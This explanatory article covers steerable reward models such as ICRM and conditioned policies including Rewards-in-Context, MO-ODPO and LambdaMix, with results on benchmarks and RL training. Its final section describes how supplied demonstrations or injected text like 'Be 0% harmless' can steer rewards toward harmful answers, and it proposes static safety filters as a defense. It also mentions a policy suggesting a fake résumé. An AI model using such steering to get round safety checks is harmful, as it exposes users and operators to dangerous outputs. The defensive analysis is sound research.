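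Sets with the same ratio can also contain different examples. Across four random seeds, the standard deviation of ICRM's average accuracy on RM-Bench was 3.5 points with one demonstration, 1.6 with eight and 1.0 with 64.

Small sets also make it harder for ICRM to follow the mix ratio. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its calibration error was 0.24 with four demonstrations, 0.13 with 16 and 0.10 with 32. The test used ratios in steps of 10%, and four examples can't represent all of these exactly. But if the researchers rounded each ratio to the nearest possible one, rounding alone would cause an error of only about 0.055, so most of the error would come from the model. A version with a fixed KL penalty had a lower error of 0.20 with four demonstrations, so weakening the penalty as examples are added helps only with larger sets.

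### Room in the input

With 64 examples, the prompt and the two responses in each example get about 85 tokens apiece, or roughly 65 English words. That is enough for a refusal but not for most detailed answers. The test prompt and response also take up some of the context window.

Length also affected ICRM's training, which excluded inputs over the token limit. An input with 16 demonstrations was much more likely to exceed that limit than an input with one. The remaining large sets therefore contained shorter responses than the original data, and ICRM trained on fewer large sets of long examples. Hong and colleagues leave a longer input limit to future work.

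A longer input takes more compute to process. Reusing stored intermediate results saves compute only while the set of examples stays the same, because in an ordinary language model the results for each example depend on those before it. Replacing the first of 64 examples to change the mix means recomputing the other 63. Rearranging the stored results does not solve this problem. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that reversing the order of stored blocks of examples significantly lowered performance, even though each block depended on only a few others.

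Selecting examples carefully can help more than using a larger set. In *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's detection with language models, four examples selected by the proposed method worked better than 20, 50 or 80 selected by other methods. Medical classification differs from comparing responses, but the reason to select examples carefully is even clearer when two objectives often agree.

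If each example contains two 500-word answers, about 12 examples fit into 16,384 tokens. If only a quarter of them are conflicting pairs, just three provide information about the balance between the objectives. Doubling the input limit would raise that number to about six, while choosing only conflicting pairs would raise it to about 12 within the original limit.

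## Using a steerable reward model

Steering a reward model immediately changes which of a language model's answers a system selects, but it changes the language model itself (the policy) only through further training.

### Choosing answers and training a policy

In best-of-n sampling, a new set of preference examples takes effect with the next request. A company could serve one customer with 80% helpfulness examples and another with 20%, using the same chatbot and reward model. New weights take effect just as quickly in guided generation with GenARM or PARM.

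However, ranking can only select from the responses the language model writes. Suppose a chatbot answers a borderline medical question in 2% of its attempts and refuses in the rest. Sixteen attempts will then include an answer only 28% of the time. The other 72% of the time, the system returns a refusal even if the reward model strongly favours helpfulness. Selection also takes a lot of compute, because the system writes 16 responses to deliver one, and ICRM scores each in a separate run.

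Reinforcement learning can make the rare answer common, but it fixes one balance between objectives in the policy's parameters. Once training ends, the policy runs without the reward model, so new demonstrations have no effect on it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that each balance therefore needs its own training run and copy of the model. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible balances for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. With a steerable reward model, the developer doesn't need to train a new reward model for each balance, but still has to train a new policy.

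### Policies that read the balance

A developer can avoid the repeated runs by training a conditioned policy, which takes the desired balance as part of its input. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, which learned to write answers that earn requested scores. The method has three stages:

1. Existing reward models score every response in a dataset for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers write the scores into the prompt and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. Bad responses are useful too, as examples of what a low score looks like.
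2. Few responses in the dataset score highly on both objectives, so the model writes 20,000 new ones with ambitious target scores. The reward models score these, and training continues on the ones that beat a threshold on at least one objective.
3. When someone uses the model, a formula turns their weights into target scores. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the training data as its target. The other objective's target falls in proportion to its weight.

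For example, if both scores run from −2 to 2, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give targets of 2 and 0.4. Equal weights give a target of 2 for both. A simpler formula that scaled each target directly with its weight would set both to 0 in that case, which amounts to asking for a mediocre answer, and it did worse in the experiments.

On prompts from HH-RLHF, Rewards-in-Context had a better trade-off curve than Rewarded Soups or five separate reinforcement learning runs, each trained for a different balance of rewards. The five runs took 1,477 hours of processor time, while Rewards-in-Context took 153.

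Its training has a limitation, though. The model imitates responses that happen to have certain scores, and it never compares two answers to find out which one suits the requested balance. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, added this comparison. Their method, MO-ODPO, writes the weights themselves into the prompt. In each training step:

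1. The system draws a random set of weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and puts them at the start of the prompt.
2. The policy writes two responses.
3. Separate reward models score both responses on each objective, without seeing the weights.
4. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the other becomes y⁻.
5. The system updates the policy with the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs.

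That loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] ),

where π is the probability under the current policy and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the log ratio as each response's score.

Suppose the two responses score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8) on helpfulness and harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sums are 0.76 and 0.48, so the more helpful response is preferred. With the weights reversed, the sums are 0.34 and 0.72, so the safer response is preferred. The same pair pushes the policy in opposite directions depending on the prefix, so a policy that ignored the prefix would have a high loss.

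Gupta and colleagues tested two small PaLM 2 models on HH-RLHF and a summarization dataset, at 11 settings of the weights. MO-ODPO's frontier lay beyond those of Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same prefix. It did not fully dominate a merge of two specialists trained with online DPO, because each specialist scored higher on its own objective. The reward models that guided training also scored the results, so the researchers also had a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare the answers. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than those of the other methods.

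One prompt was a question about how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. At a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO policy advised against it and listed the risks, while the policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake résumé. At a weight of 0.2, both policies refused.

The choice of weights in training affects how well the policy can be steered. On HH-RLHF, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summarization data, drawing mostly balanced weights kept the policy near a single point. Even when conditioning works, it can "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them", as Gupta and colleagues put it.

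Newer methods try to make the policy respond more reliably. *One Model for All* trains a policy by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of weights. Lee and colleagues instead keep shifting the training weights towards the balances on which the current policy performs worst. Their method took 8.95 hours of processor time, about a tenth of what separate runs needed, and had the best frontier on most of their tasks.

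In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) move the weights out of the prompt. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one small set of extra parameters per objective and mixes the sets in the requested proportions. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the weights moved the average helpfulness score by 1.931, compared with 0.300 for a policy given the weights in its prompt. The prompted policy also moved in the wrong direction five times, compared with once for LambdaMix. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored higher on both objectives than all ten policies trained separately for fixed balances, so conditioning on the weights need not lower quality.

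ICRM could in principle provide the rewards for training a policy conditioned on a mix ratio. At each training step, the developer would draw a ratio, write it into the policy's prompt and give ICRM demonstrations in the same ratio. The policy's users could then specify the ratio as a number instead of supplying examples. Any distortion in how ICRM's rewards vary with the ratio would carry over to the policy.

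### ICRM's reinforcement learning test

Hong and colleagues instead tested ICRM by using it to train a model on mathematics. They gave ICRM the same eight demonstrations from RM-Bench throughout, each with a correct solution marked "chosen" and an incorrect one marked "rejected". The policy, a small base model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

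Other runs used rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on the same preference data as ICRM, or from a verifier that checks the final answer against the known solution. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, and how well each reward model's scores correlated with correctness before training.

| Source of the reward | Correlation with correctness | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
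|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.2% |
| Verifier | – | 50.4% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 0.663 | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 0.685 | 50.2% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 0.691 | 53.8% |

All four rewards improved the policy a great deal, and the better version of ICRM scored highest without access to the answers to the training problems. It beat the Bradley-Terry model by 12 problems out of 500, or 2.4 points, which is about the standard error of a single score. Much of this lead may be due to chance, since the two versions of ICRM finished 3.6 points apart even though they correlated almost equally well with correctness. In the February version of the paper, which used a different base model, ICRM reached 45.4%, the verifier 45.0% and the Bradley-Terry model 44.6%.

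A reward model can match a verifier that has the correct answers. One possible reason is that the verifier gives no guidance when all eight answers to a problem are wrong. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. A reward model still ranks the eight answers, and some wrong solutions contain better reasoning than others.

The result is also surprising because ICRM, with eight demonstrations, is only 58.5% accurate on the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench. Mistakes by a 1.7-billion-parameter base model are presumably easier to spot than those in the benchmark.

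ICRM acted as a static reward model in this experiment because the demonstrations never changed. The experiment shows that its scores can train a policy, but not that a policy can move along a trade-off curve. To show that, the researchers would have to train policies with several mix ratios and plot the results, or train a conditioned policy. A run with the labels of the eight pairs swapped would show how much the demonstrations contributed.

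### The reward formula

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so Hong and colleagues combine ICRM's utility u and confidence s:

R = Softplus(s) × u, where Softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s).

Softplus makes the confidence positive. The researchers call the formula heuristic, and it has a flaw. ICRM's training depends only on the difference between two utilities, so adding the same constant to both leaves the loss unchanged. The ranking by R can change, however, as in this example, where the confidences are the values after Softplus:

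| Response | Utility | Confidence | Reward | Reward after subtracting 2 from both utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −4.5 |

ICRM prefers A in a direct comparison because A has the higher utility. The formula gives B the higher reward before the subtraction and A the higher reward after it, although both sets of utilities fit the training data equally well. Adding a constant k to every utility adds k times ICRM's confidence in that response to each response's reward. The arbitrary zero point of the utilities therefore determines whether confidence raises or lowers the reward the policy receives, and by how much. Comparing each reward with the group's average doesn't remove the problem, because the added amount differs between responses.

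If every response had the same confidence, the formula would only rescale the utilities and the ranking would stay the same. The training loss doesn't ensure equal confidence, because it depends on the sum of the two confidences in a pair, which is ideally 81 with eight demonstrations and λ = 0.1, but not on how that sum is split between the responses.

A developer could fix the zero point by subtracting the group's average utility before multiplying. In the example, the average is 0.75, so A gets 0.25 and B gets −0.75. Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change these values. Using u alone would be simpler, but the experiment includes no run with u alone, so it doesn't show whether the confidence helps.

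### Who sets the mix

ICRM followed reversed safety labels with up to 89% accuracy, so anyone who supplies its demonstrations can make it favour harmful answers. Rewards-in-Context has a similar weakness because a malicious user can request harmful target scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend additional checks and filters.

An operator can easily limit numerical weights, for instance by rejecting any harmlessness weight below 0.3. But if the policy reads the weights as ordinary text, a user might type a second instruction such as "Be 0% harmless" into the message, and the policy might follow it. LambdaMix sets the weights outside the prompt, so users cannot change them by typing.

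Limiting demonstrations is harder, because the operator has to know which objective each example favours. The operator could keep a library of vetted pairs and let users choose a ratio between, say, 20% and 80%. Users would then lose the main attraction of steering by examples, which is the ability to convey a criterion that nobody anticipated.

Vetting the examples isn't enough by itself. Correctly labelled answers to benign questions still made the Llama version of ICRM prefer the harmful answer on about a quarter of harmful prompts.

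An operator can therefore test each new set of demonstrations on dangerous requests before using it, but a small test can miss rare failures. A set that makes the model prefer the harmful answer 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 test pairs without an error.

These difficulties are a reason to keep the strictest limits outside the steerable model. A static safety model could discard dangerous candidates before ICRM ranks the rest, so no mix of examples could bring them back. Its single operating point is an advantage here because users cannot move it. If safety were only one term in a weighted sum, a dangerous candidate could still rank first if it scored high enough on helpfulness.

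During policy training, the same safety model could give a fixed low reward to any response it flags, even if the demonstrations favour it. Demonstrations used for training also deserve stricter review than those used for selection, because a policy trained on a bad set keeps what it learned until someone retrains it. With selection, an operator can replace a bad set before the next request.

A fixed limit, however, brings back the rigidity that steering is supposed to remove. If the safety model flags a nurse's question about overdoses, no choice of examples will get the nurse an answer. This is a reason to keep the limit narrow, so that it covers only what no user of the system should receive, such as working instructions for a bomb, and leaves the nurse's question to the steerable part.
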